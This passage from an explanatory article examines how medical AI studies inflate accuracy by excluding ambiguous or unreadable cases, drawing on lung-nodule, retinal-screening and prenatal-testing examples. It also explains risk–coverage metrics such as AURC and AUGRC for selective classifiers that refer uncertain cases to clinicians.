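All 98 patients with an indeterminate Lumipulse result appear in the FDA's table, so readers can decide how to count them. Researchers can also remove difficult patients before the test or model has given a result, in which case those patients don't appear in any table.

Suppose a panel of doctors looks at the scans of the 1,000 invented patients and removes 300 on whom its members disagree. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they are the 300 whom the model scores at 10% or 20%. The model's accuracy on the other 700 is then 91%, the same as with the grey zone. With the grey zone, that figure also holds in the clinic, because the model withholds an answer there too from patients who score 10% or 20%. Without a grey zone, the model's accuracy in the clinic is 84%, because no panel removes those patients and the model answers all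 1,000.

A clinic can apply a rule to its next patient if the rule uses the model's score or an automatic check of image quality. It can't apply one that depends on a biopsy result it doesn't have yet, or on the opinions of four radiologists. (If it had those, it would hardly need the model.)

Exclusion by final diagnosis is hard to spot because it often happens at recruitment. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* describes models developed on well-characterised patients and healthy volunteers instead of people whose diagnosis was in doubt. Researchers didn't invite those people, so the list of exclusions doesn't include them.

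### Lung nodules rated 3 out of 5

A lung nodule is a small spot on a CT scan that may or may not be cancer. Many models that classify nodules use LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest scans in which up to four radiologists rated each nodule from 1 (probably benign) to 5 (probably malignant). Few of the patients have a confirmed diagnosis. *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* (2022) puts the number with any diagnostic data at 157. Researchers therefore use the ratings as labels. They usually treat nodules rated below 3 as benign and those above 3 as malignant, and drop those rated 3.

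In *A Combination of Shape and Texture Features for Classification of Pulmonary Nodules* (2016), Dhara, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured performance with and without the middle group, the 349 of 891 nodules (39%) with a combined rating of 3. The area under the curve (AUC) in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

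| Nodules rated 3 | Nodules used | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 542 | 0.95 | 90% | 86% |
| Counted as benign | 891 | 0.88 | 83% | 81% |
| Counted as malignant | 891 | 0.85 | 76% | 75% |

If the classifier still ranked the clear nodules as well as before, the fall to 0.88 means that it ranked a malignant nodule above one rated 3 in only about 83% of pairs. But part of the fall comes from wrong labels. Some of the 349 nodules were presumably cancer and others were not, so each of the last two rows mislabels some of them. The true AUC for all 891 nodules could lie outside the range 0.85 to 0.88.

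Nissar and Mir (2025), in *Evaluation of Radiomics and Machine Learning for Classifying Pulmonary Nodules*, repeated the comparison with other classifiers. Their best sensitivity was 81.4% without the nodules rated 3, 80.5% when those nodules were counted as malignant and 72.3% when they were counted as benign. The small difference between the first two figures is weak evidence that including the middle group does not hurt performance, because a classifier can keep its sensitivity up by calling more nodules malignant, and each figure is the best of many combinations of methods.

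The size of the middle group depends on how researchers combine the ratings. *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (2022) used the median and dropped 612 of 2,557 nodules (24%). *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) used the mean and dropped 949 of 2,505 (38%). *Predicting Lung Nodule Malignancies* (2018) also used an average and dropped 1,114 of 2,340 (48%). Two models with the same AUC may therefore have been tested on nodules of quite different difficulty. *Experimenting with Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2020) also removed low-resolution images and images "highly doubtful as to their malignancy", which would be hard for another research group to repeat.

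The practice continues in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026), which dropped ratings of 3. Narayanan warned that this doesn't make the model more reliable in the clinic, where indeterminate nodules still turn up. The study treated each radiologist's rating as a separate case, so a nodule that one radiologist rated 3 and another rated 4 stayed in as high-risk. Even without the ambiguous ratings, both models had an AUC of about 0.55, little better than guessing.

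### Spectrum bias

Sensitivity and specificity depend on which ill and which healthy patients a study includes. A model gives high scores to large, spiky cancers and low scores to small, smooth, harmless nodules. If a study leaves out early cancers and harmless nodules that resemble cancer, the two groups' scores overlap less and measured accuracy rises, although the model hasn't changed. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias, and it can affect any diagnostic test. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns of it in vendors' collections of chest X-rays, which may contain too much obvious disease.

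The effect appears even when both comparisons leave out the nodules rated 3. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* (2018) reports an AUC of 0.974 for separating nodules rated 1 from those rated 4 or 5. When the benign group also included nodules rated 2, the AUC was 0.938. Among pairs with one nodule from each group, the share that the model ranked in the wrong order rose from 2.6% to 6.2%.

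Selecting cases by radiologists' ratings especially favours a model because the radiologists and the model use the same images. A radiologist gives a rating of 1 or 5 when size, outline and density all suggest the same diagnosis, and the model measures these features too. In the analysis by Dhara and colleagues, the diameter of the nodule's largest slice alone had an AUC of 0.89.

The older results of 0.95 and above still validly measure how well a model reproduces radiologists' opinions on nodules they found fairly easy. They don't estimate how well it would find cancer among all the nodules in a screening programme, because the middle group is missing and most of the labels are opinions.

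### Eye photographs that the software rejects

IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorized. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness, and no doctor has to read the images. Its built-in quality check can reject a photograph, which makes the result invalid rather than indeterminate. Unlike the removal of nodules rated 3, the same check is used on new patients outside the trial, but the trial's accuracy figures still leave out patients whose photographs were rejected.

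*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes in primary care, of whom 892 completed the procedures. The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% are based on 819 of those 892. Another 40 had no complete reference grade, and the software rejected the photographs of the remaining 33. Imageability, the share of patients with a reference grade for whom the software gave an answer, was 819 of 852, or 96.1%.

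The trial's worst-case analysis covers only the 40 patients without a reference grade. Assuming that every missing grade would have contradicted the software lowers sensitivity to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. That calculation excludes the 33 patients with rejected photographs, ten of whom had the disease, but the paper gives enough detail to add them. In raw counts, the software detected 173 of the 198 ill patients it gave a result for (87.4%). If the ten count as missed, sensitivity is 173 of 208, or 83.2%, which is below the trial's target of 85%. If the clinic refers everyone with a rejected photograph to an eye doctor, sensitivity is 88.0%. Specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3% in both cases.

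Papers that cite the trial can omit these exclusions. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* gives the 87.2% and 90.7% as results from trials "involving 900 patients".

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues name spectrum bias in laboratory studies as one likely reason for the ten-point drop. Their study also used a stricter reference standard, with photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and clinic staff with four hours' training took the software's pictures. The drop is therefore larger than the effect of spectrum bias alone.

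Google's system for the same disease showed a similar contrast between stored images and working clinics. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested it on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. They left out 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) because the software, a local grader or both had judged them unreadable. On the rest, sensitivity was 97% and specificity 96%. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusion may have inflated the software's performance. The exclusions also depended partly on a human grader, whom a clinic using the software alone would not have.

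Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed nurses using the system in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. According to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, many of which nurses had taken in poor light. The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that the researchers later changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected images.

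The rejection rates of over 20% in Thailand and 4% in the IDx-DR trial can't be compared directly, so they don't show that IDx-DR copes better with poor photographs. The Thai rate is a share of images, while the IDx-DR rate is a share of patients after as many as five retries. Only 65% of the patients in the IDx-DR trial completed the photographs at the first attempt, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. A clinic without time for retries or drops would have had many more failures with the same software. Failures also vary by setting. In a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, reported in MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*, photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics.

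A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included patients with unreadable images in its count of referrals. It reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. It also reports that 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) needed a referral because of eye disease, unreadable images or poor vision. A hospital planning its appointments needs the referral rate at least as much as the accuracy.

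### Prenatal tests without a result

Pregnant women can have a blood test for chromosome abnormalities in the fetus, such as Down's syndrome (trisomy 21). The laboratory analyses loose fragments of DNA in the mother's blood, some of which come from the placenta. If the placenta's share, called the fetal fraction, is below a limit, usually 2% to 4%, the laboratory reports a "no call". According to *Maternal Characteristics, First-Trimester Biomarkers and Cell-Free DNA Fetal Fraction*, the test detects more than 99% of trisomy 21 cases, with a false positive rate below 0.1%, but a test failure "is not a neutral event".

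No-calls are uncommon. *Implementation of circulating cell-free DNA screening for fetal aneuploidies* puts them at 1% to 5% of tests in most studies, so leaving them out may seem harmless. But abnormal pregnancies are over-represented among them. A small placenta may be one reason, since it could release less DNA. The meta-analysis *Accuracy of non-invasive prenatal testing using cell-free DNA* cites a large study in which 1 in 38 pregnancies with a failed test had a chromosome abnormality, compared with 1 in 236 overall. The share of abnormal pregnancies that get no result is

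no-call rate × (frequency of abnormality among no-calls / frequency overall)

With these frequencies and a no-call rate of 3%, about 19% of abnormal pregnancies get no result. A test that detects 99% of the abnormal pregnancies with a result would therefore detect only about 81% of all abnormal pregnancies. In a smaller study cited by the same meta-analysis, 20 of the 125 abnormal pregnancies with a known test outcome (16%) got no result. The drop in detection is probably smaller for Down's syndrome alone, because the link with no-calls is clearest for other abnormalities, particularly trisomies 13 and 18 and triploidy (a complete extra set of chromosomes).

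*The clinical utility of DNA-based screening for fetal aneuploidy* seems to offer more reassuring but limited evidence. In 2,681 pregnancies from the general population, 150 first tests failed, and all 65 women who got a result from a second sample tested negative. Even if 1 in 38 such women carried an abnormal pregnancy, a group of 65 would include none about 18% of the time. Women whose second test succeeds may also be at lower risk than those whose test fails again.

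Counting every no-call as positive would catch the abnormal pregnancies among them, but 37 of every 38 women added to the positives would have a normal pregnancy. With a no-call rate of 3%, false positives would rise from less than 0.1% to about 3% of normal pregnancies. A second blood sample gives a result in 50% to 75% of cases, according to *Implementation of circulating cell-free DNA screening for fetal aneuploidies*, but it delays the diagnosis if the pregnancy is abnormal.

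The no-call rate also depends on the design of the test. Hancock, Ben‐Shachar and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical experience across the fetal‐fraction spectrum of a non‐invasive prenatal screening approach*, describe a test that gave results to 99.9% of 58,105 women. With so few results withheld, accuracy at low fetal fractions matters more. The researchers sought pregnancy outcomes for every woman who tested positive but only 18% of those who tested negative, so they had to infer the test's sensitivity.

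*Incorporating DNA Sequencing into Current Prenatal Screening Practice for Down's Syndrome* pointed out, when the tests were new, that descriptions of their efficacy tended to ignore failures. A later review, *Cell-Free Fetal DNA for Prenatal Screening of Aneuploidies and Autosomal Trisomies*, still found five studies that didn't give their no-call rate. *First‐Trimester Cell‐Free DNA Screening for Common Trisomies Using Rolling‐Circle Amplification*, a recent study, reported 40 no-calls among 2,729 pregnancies. The test missed no case of trisomy 21, but that counts only the 2,689 women who got a result. No-calls were more common when the fetus had extra fluid at the back of the neck, which is a warning sign of a chromosome abnormality.

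### Patients whose true diagnosis nobody knows

A serious defence of dropping ambiguous patients is that accuracy can't be measured without a right answer. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of lung cancer screening, excluded nodules with a median rating of 3 from a pretraining set because nobody could reliably call them benign or malignant. If researchers label all such nodules benign, a model that correctly identifies a cancer among them is scored as wrong.

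Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show that ambiguous cases reveal little about a model. They used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, took the majority answer as correct, and scored three other radiologists against it. The three were right 95% of the time where all five had agreed, but 63% of the time where only three of the five had. The second figure is close to the 60% predicted by the paper's theory, in which an expert's expected accuracy equals the share of experts who chose the majority answer. Tossing a coin would score 50%, so skill makes little difference on these cases.

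The same uncertainty can make a poor model look good. When detecting tubes and other devices on the X-rays, radiologists had an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.98 on images where all five labels agreed, and two leading AI models scored more than 22 points lower. On the most disputed images, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72 and the models scored slightly higher. Earlier work on this collection had reported expert-level performance because a model scored 0.60 overall and radiologists 0.62. Elangovan and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading because the overall scores include images too disputed to show a difference between the model and radiologists.

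Their result is a good argument against scoring ambiguous patients on a guessed label. It doesn't justify omitting these patients from the published results, because the model will still give them an answer when it is in use. Agreement doesn't make a label correct, either. In the Thai study of stored photographs, specialists mainly reviewed images on which the software and the local grader disagreed. When they checked a sample of the agreed images, they confirmed 96.2% of the answers. Extending that rate to all the unchecked images lowered the software's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%, presumably because the software and the grader had both missed disease in some of the many images they called healthy.

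The most direct remedy is to find out what the ambiguous patients had. For a lung nodule, this means a biopsy or repeat scans over several years. *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction* (2022) used 180 nodules with a laboratory diagnosis to relabel similar-looking nodules in LIDC-IDRI. Models trained on the new labels performed better, and better still when the training data included the uncertain nodules. But doctors don't biopsy nodules at random, so the 180 may not represent the full range of nodules.

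Follow-up is also hard when the next test carries a risk. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-up in Patients With Non-invasive Prenatal Screening Failures*, traced 378 women whose prenatal test had failed. Only 135 of them chose amniocentesis, which samples the fluid around the fetus. For the others, researchers have to rely on the outcome of the pregnancy.

A second opinion is cheaper and can show which labels are simply wrong. *Beyond Performance Metrics* (2026) used a model to pick out brain scans whose grades for age-related damage looked inconsistent, and had a new radiologist regrade them. Their grades changed by an average of 1.75 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.75 for scans near the boundary between two grades and 0.25 for scans on which the model and the original grade agreed. Each group contained only four scans, so these averages are very uncertain.

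A label can record any remaining doubt as a probability. If three of four radiologists call a nodule malignant, the label is 75%, and a model scores 0.75 of a point for a yes and 0.25 for a no. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) found that taking confidence in the labels into account changed the ranking of models on medical imaging benchmarks. They ask researchers to publish every individual annotation. This would also help with LIDC-IDRI, because a median rating of 3 can come from four radiologists who all chose 3, or from two who chose 1 and two who chose 5. However, the share of radiologists who suspect cancer is not the probability of cancer, and a patient's risk is not 50% just because all four radiologists are unsure.

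A study can also report results for the ambiguous group separately. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting performance at each level of expert agreement. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) instead gives a range, with uncertain findings counted pessimistically at one end and optimistically at the other. *Meta Ordinal Regression Forest for Medical Image Classification with Ordinal Labels* (2022) keeps "unsure" lung nodules as a third class and reports that training on them improved classification of the other two.

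Radiologists found 349 nodules doubtful. Even without knowing which of them are cancer, researchers can report how many the model classifies as malignant and how many it scores close to 0% or 100%. If nearly all the scores are that extreme, a grey zone based on them would include few of these nodules.

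## Measuring error and coverage together

A grey zone can catch the patients a model is likely to get wrong only if their scores fall inside it. Of two equally accurate models, one may give middling scores to most of the patients it gets wrong, so a narrow zone removes most of its errors. The other may be wrong as often when its score is 98% as when it is 60%, so even a wide zone leaves many of its errors. Researchers tell such models apart by varying the width of the zone and recording the error rate at each level of coverage.

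### A risk–coverage curve from ten predictions

Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective classifier" for a model that may abstain. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, define it as a classifier, which produces an answer for every patient, paired with a selection function, which accepts or withholds that answer. The selection function usually withholds any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold.

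The confidence score measures how far to trust a yes or no answer. If a model answers yes when the probability of disease is above 50%, the simplest confidence score is the probability of the answer it gives. A patient with a 10% probability of disease gets a no with 90% confidence. A confidence threshold of 80% creates a grey zone from 20% to 80%. Zones set this way are always centred on 50%. For an off-centre zone, such as the earlier one from 10% to 60%, a designer can instead rank patients by the expected loss of their best answer. Confidence can also come from other sources, such as agreement among several models.

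Suppose a model has answered for ten patients, listed here from the most to the least confident answer:

| Patient | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | Right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 92% | Right | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | Wrong | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 85% | Right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
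| 7 | 80% | Wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | 72% | Wrong | 80% | 38% | 30% |
| 9 | 64% | Right | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | 55% | Right | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Each row is a possible threshold. At 85%, six patients get an answer and one answer is wrong, so the selective risk is 1/6. The generalized risk divides that one error by all ten patients, so it equals the selective risk multiplied by the coverage. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

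Abstaining can raise the selective risk. The two least confident answers in the table are both right, so withholding them raises the error rate among decided patients from 30% to 38%. The generalized risk can't rise this way, because withholding an answer never adds an error.

The curve depends on how many answers are wrong and on how well the model's confidence separates wrong answers from right ones. The error rate fixes the right-hand end of the curve, which is at 30% for any model with three errors in ten. The confidence ranking determines where the errors appear along the curve. If the three errors had been the three least confident answers, the curve would have stayed at zero up to a coverage of 70%. A developer can therefore improve the curve by reducing the number of errors or by ranking them lower, and a single curve doesn't show at a glance which has happened.

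### Reducing the curve to one number

The most common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all coverages, so a lower value is better. For the ten patients, the AURC is 0.166, the average of the selective-risk column.

A second measure, AUROC_f (the f stands for failure), shows only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of them, so AUROC_f is 0.67. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong answer has a lower confidence than every right one. AUROC_f differs from the AUC in the lung-nodule studies, which compares malignant nodules with benign ones. It does not depend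 on the number of errors, so a model that is wrong for 40% of patients can score higher than one that is wrong for 2%.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a third measure, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). It is the share of all patients who get a wrong answer, averaged over all coverages, and it lies between 0 and 0.5. If every error counts the same, it follows directly from the two abilities:

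AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

Here acc is the accuracy when the model decides every case. The formula also describes a draw of two random patients. AUGRC is the probability that the first patient got a wrong answer and that this answer was more confident than the second patient's. The first term covers draws in which the second patient's answer was right, and the second term covers draws in which both were wrong. (The paper describes the draw without fixing which patient comes first, which gives a probability twice as large.)

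The invented model with 1,000 patients is right for 900 of them when every error counts the same. Its AUROC_f, counting ties as half, is 0.80. Its AUGRC is therefore

0.20 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023

On average over all coverages, 2.3% of its patients get a wrong answer. A rival with an accuracy of only 85% but an AUROC_f of 0.90 scores

0.10 × 0.85 × 0.15 + ½ × 0.15² = 0.013 + 0.011 = 0.024

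The rival model makes 50 more errors per 1,000 patients, but its better ranking almost makes up for them. If its AUROC_f were 0.91, the two models would score the same. The second term remains even when all the errors are ranked last, so a model with an accuracy below 78% couldn't match 0.023 even with perfect ranking.

The result depends slightly on how the area is calculated. For the ten patients, averaging the last column gives 0.130, while joining the points with straight lines gives 0.115, which matches the formula. The difference is the error rate divided by twice the number of patients, so it is negligible in a large study. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that the difference can still change the outcome of a comparison.

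### Whether a few confident errors count too much

A second hypothetical model is also wrong for three of ten patients, but for patients 1, 9 and 10. It has the same accuracy (70%) and AUROC_f (0.67) as the first model, and therefore the same AUGRC (0.115). But its AURC is 0.324, nearly twice as high, because its most confident answer is wrong. Its selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33% and 25% as the next three answers, all correct, are included.

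Traub and colleagues object to this. They require a summary measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same, but AURC does not always do so. A third model, wrong for patients 4, 6, 7 and 8, has lower accuracy (60%) and a lower AUROC_f (0.63) than the second, yet its AURC is better (0.256). Its AUGRC is worse, as expected, at 0.170 compared with 0.115 for the second model.

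The cause lies in how much each error weighs. With *N* patients, an error at position *t* in the confidence ranking adds these amounts:

- to AURC, (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*) / *N*
- to AUGRC, (*N* − *t* + ½) / *N*²

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is an error rate in which each error's weight depends only on its position in the confidence ranking. This weight can grow without limit as the number of patients increases. In a test set of 1,000, an error on the most confident answer counts about 11 times as much as an error on the middle-ranked answer under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

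Traub and colleagues found the same problem on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. One confidence method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another, but a worse AURC because of a few of its 446 errors. The images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Medical reference standards are often doubtful too. If a clear scan is labeled with the wrong diagnosis, a good model will confidently give an answer that counts as an error, and AURC will penalize the model heavily.

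They also compared 13 confidence methods on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six, in rankings averaged over 500 resampled test sets. Only one of the datasets, CAMELYON-17, is medical. It contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some of it cancerous. On its original test images, the two measures ranked all 13 methods identically.

The heavier weights can also be useful. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) chose a variant of AURC over AUGRC to emphasize errors among the most confident answers. The two measures ranked its methods in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. A clinic that lets software clear only the safest third of its scans has a similar reason to care most about errors in that third. AUGRC is the better default when nobody knows which coverages a clinic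 will use. If the range is known, Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area over that range only.

Neither area distinguishes a missed cancer from a false alarm. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with the same selective risk at every coverage can make errors that differ greatly in harm, and that AURC can even rank the system with the more harmful errors as better. The first result applies to any measure calculated from the curve alone, including AUGRC when all errors count the same. Researchers can avoid this by weighting errors by harm when they calculate the curve, for example by counting a missed case as four errors, which AUGRC allows.

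### What a clinic learns from one threshold

A clinic runs its software at one threshold, but an area under a curve averages over many thresholds the clinic will never use. Suppose a clinic can review 20% of its cases. The first ten-patient model is wrong for three of the eight patients it decides, and the second for only one. By AURC the first model is about twice as good, and by AUGRC the two are equal, but this clinic should prefer the second. If it could review 60% of its cases, it should prefer the first, which makes no errors among its four most confident answers.

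Such reversals also occur in experiments. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports one in which the method with the better area did well at coverages of 50% to 70% but missed more critical cases at 80%.

A clinic can also use a single operating point to estimate its review workload and the errors that will remain. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested two neural networks on brain scans for tumours. Accuracy was about 96.3% when they decided every scan and about 98.0% when they decided 95% of them. Per 1,000 scans, a radiologist would review 50, and wrong answers from the network would fall from about 37 to 19. The network would therefore have been wrong about more than a third of the scans it referred, compared with 2% of those it decided. The paper describes this setting as a candidate that has not been validated, because it had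 no atypical or degraded images to test.

Traub and colleagues accept the selective risk for this purpose but favor AUGRC for comparing methods during development. A study can report both. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports the ranking measure, AURC and the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, with calibration reported separately. Researchers can also draw risk-coverage curves for separate groups of patients.

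Pugnana and Ruggieri instead measure how well the model separates ill from healthy people among the cases it decides at each coverage. That figure depends on which patients the model leaves out. Dreiseitl and Osl (2011), in *Effect of reject option on classifier performance*, tested two kinds of abstention on data for diagnosing heart attacks. Withholding an answer when the probability was near 50% raised the AUC, a measure of this separation, but withholding one for unusual patients lowered it. Neither noticeably changed the calibration. Abstaining on unusual patients may still be right despite the lower AUC, because they may have been easy to rank in the test data but be the patients for whom a model is least trustworthy elsewhere.

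### Calibration and ranking in a Pap-smear study

A model that gives every answer with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC_f is 0.5 and no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with badly calibrated confidences can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, found that the two properties moved in opposite directions. They used Herlev, a public set of 917 images of single cervical cells, 675 of them abnormal. They trained two small neural networks to tell normal from abnormal cells, then compared the better network with an average of the two. Testing took five rounds, and each image was in the test set once.

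| | Better single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Calibration error | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells called abnormal | 21 | 11 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The average of two networks had a higher calibration error in four of the five rounds, but a lower AURC in all five. Albzour and Lam attribute both results to averaging, which moves the confidence towards the middle when the networks disagree. This can make the stated confidence too low, but it also lowers the confidence in errors that only one network made with confidence.

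They had already calibrated each network by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant. This cut the single network's calibration error from 5.3% to 2.5%. When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling can't change which answers are more confident than others, so it left that network's ranking of errors unchanged.

The jump from 18.3% to 72.8% is the study's most striking result but also its least stable, because it depends entirely on each model's most confident error. The single network's most confident error came about 170 answers down the list, and if that cell was mislabelled, the network's figure could have been much higher. The averaged model got its first 668 or so answers right, which is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.45%. The real upper limit is higher, because the researchers chose the threshold using the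 test results.

The averaged model is not clearly the better choice for screening either. It made fewer errors in total than the single network but missed four more abnormal cells. When both models decide every case, the single network does less harm if a missed abnormal cell is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Most screening programmes would put the ratio higher. Albzour and Lam point out that AURC does not distinguish between these two kinds of error, and that abnormal cells make up nearly three-quarters of their images, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal.

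### Why errors don't all come last

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a model falls short of a perfect ordering, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. A 90% accurate model with a perfect ordering would make no errors until its coverage passed 90%. The invented model has a selective risk of 5% at 80% coverage, so its gap there is five percentage points. The average gap over all coverages is the "excess" AURC that some studies report.

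They trace the gap to five sources:

- cases that are ambiguous whatever the model does
- a model too simple for the true pattern
- a confidence score that puts cases in the wrong order
- chance, because the test set is finite
- imperfect training, or new data that differ from the training data

The invented model's gap comes entirely from the first source, because ill and healthy patients share the same scores. Its AUROC_f of 0.80 is the highest possible with those scores, so a low AUROC_f does not prove that a confidence score is bad.

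Recalibration helps little with the third source. Any adjustment that keeps confidences in the same order leaves the gap unchanged. Temperature scaling can reorder some cases when there are more than two possible answers. But in experiments with three networks on everyday photographs, it improved calibration and left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, which agrees with the Pap-smear result. These experiments count all errors equally, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the gap would need a different definition if some errors were worse than others.

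### Thyroid nodules with three possible outcomes

Many people have lumps in the thyroid gland, most of them benign, and doctors use ultrasound to decide which ones need a fine-needle biopsy. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a system that suggests a biopsy, suggests no biopsy, or sends the image to a radiologist. They used 5,000 images, of which 3,574 (71%) showed malignant lumps, and tested every image with networks that hadn't trained on it.

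The system averages five networks and applies two filters:

1. If the networks disagree too much about an image, it goes to a radiologist. The researchers set this limit so that about 80% of images would pass.
2. If an image passes, a low average probability of cancer leads to "no biopsy" and a high one to "biopsy". Anything in between goes to a radiologist.

They chose the limits on separate sets of 400 images, aiming for 98% of the "no biopsy" suggestions and 95% of the "biopsy" suggestions to be right.

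Radiologists would have had to review 1,557 of the 5,000 images (31.1%). Of the 3,574 malignant nodules, the software suggested no biopsy for 14 (0.4%), sent 708 to review and suggested a biopsy for 2,852. Sadib and colleagues report the 708 as unresolved rather than detected, which avoids crediting the software with diagnoses that radiologists have yet to make.

The results are weaker for the 1,426 benign nodules. Only 429 (30%) got a "no biopsy" suggestion, while 849 (60%) went to review and 148 got a "biopsy" suggestion. The 14 missed cancers make up 3.2% of the 443 "no biopsy" suggestions, above the researchers' 2% target. If only 5% of nodules were malignant and nothing else changed, missed cancers would make up a far smaller share of the "no biopsy" suggestions, but only 29% of the "biopsy" suggestions would be right.

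The limits were unstable across five rounds of testing. The probability of cancer below which the system suggested no biopsy ranged from 1% to 38%, and the share of images sent to review ranged from 23% to 39%. Few images had a low probability of cancer, so each limit depended on a small number of cases.

Sadib and colleagues also compared three ways of measuring doubt:

| Measure of doubt | AURC | AUGRC | Sent to review | Malignant nodules given "no biopsy" |
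|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (mutual information) | 0.045 | 0.030 | 31.1% | 0.39% |
| Variance of the five probabilities | 0.036 | 0.026 | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Probability of the likelier answer | 0.031 | 0.023 | 32.3% | 0.14% |

The simplest measure, in the last row, ranked errors best on both areas. With the system's overall accuracy of 88.8%, the formula implies an AUROC_f of about 0.83 for this measure and 0.76 for disagreement. The researchers kept disagreement as their main measure because it was the subject of their original question, but they say it wasn't the best. At the chosen setting, the differences in missed cancers were small enough to be due to chance.

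Averaging helped much less here than in the Pap-smear study, where it halved the AURC on 917 cell images. With the best measure of doubt, the five networks together had an AURC of 0.0310, compared with 0.0324 for a single network, a reduction of less than 5%. The Pap-smear result is a poor guide to how much averaging will help elsewhere.

### The same system on another dataset

Sadib and colleagues then froze the networks, the calibration and all the limits, and ran the system on 614 images from a different collection, 38% of them malignant. For this test, they had chosen a stricter first filter, which only about half of the original images would pass. The system sent 83.7% of the new images to a radiologist, up from 31.1%. Part of that rise comes from the stricter filter, so they also tested the system with the original filter, and it sent 63.0% to review.

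| | Original images, original filter | New images, original filter | New images, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 | 614 | 614 |
| Sent to review | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| "No biopsy" (malignant) | 443 (14) | 6 (0) | 6 (0) |
| "Biopsy" (benign) | 3,000 (148) | 221 (83) | 94 (22) |
| Selective risk | 4.7% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| Generalized risk | 3.2% | 13.5% | 3.6% |

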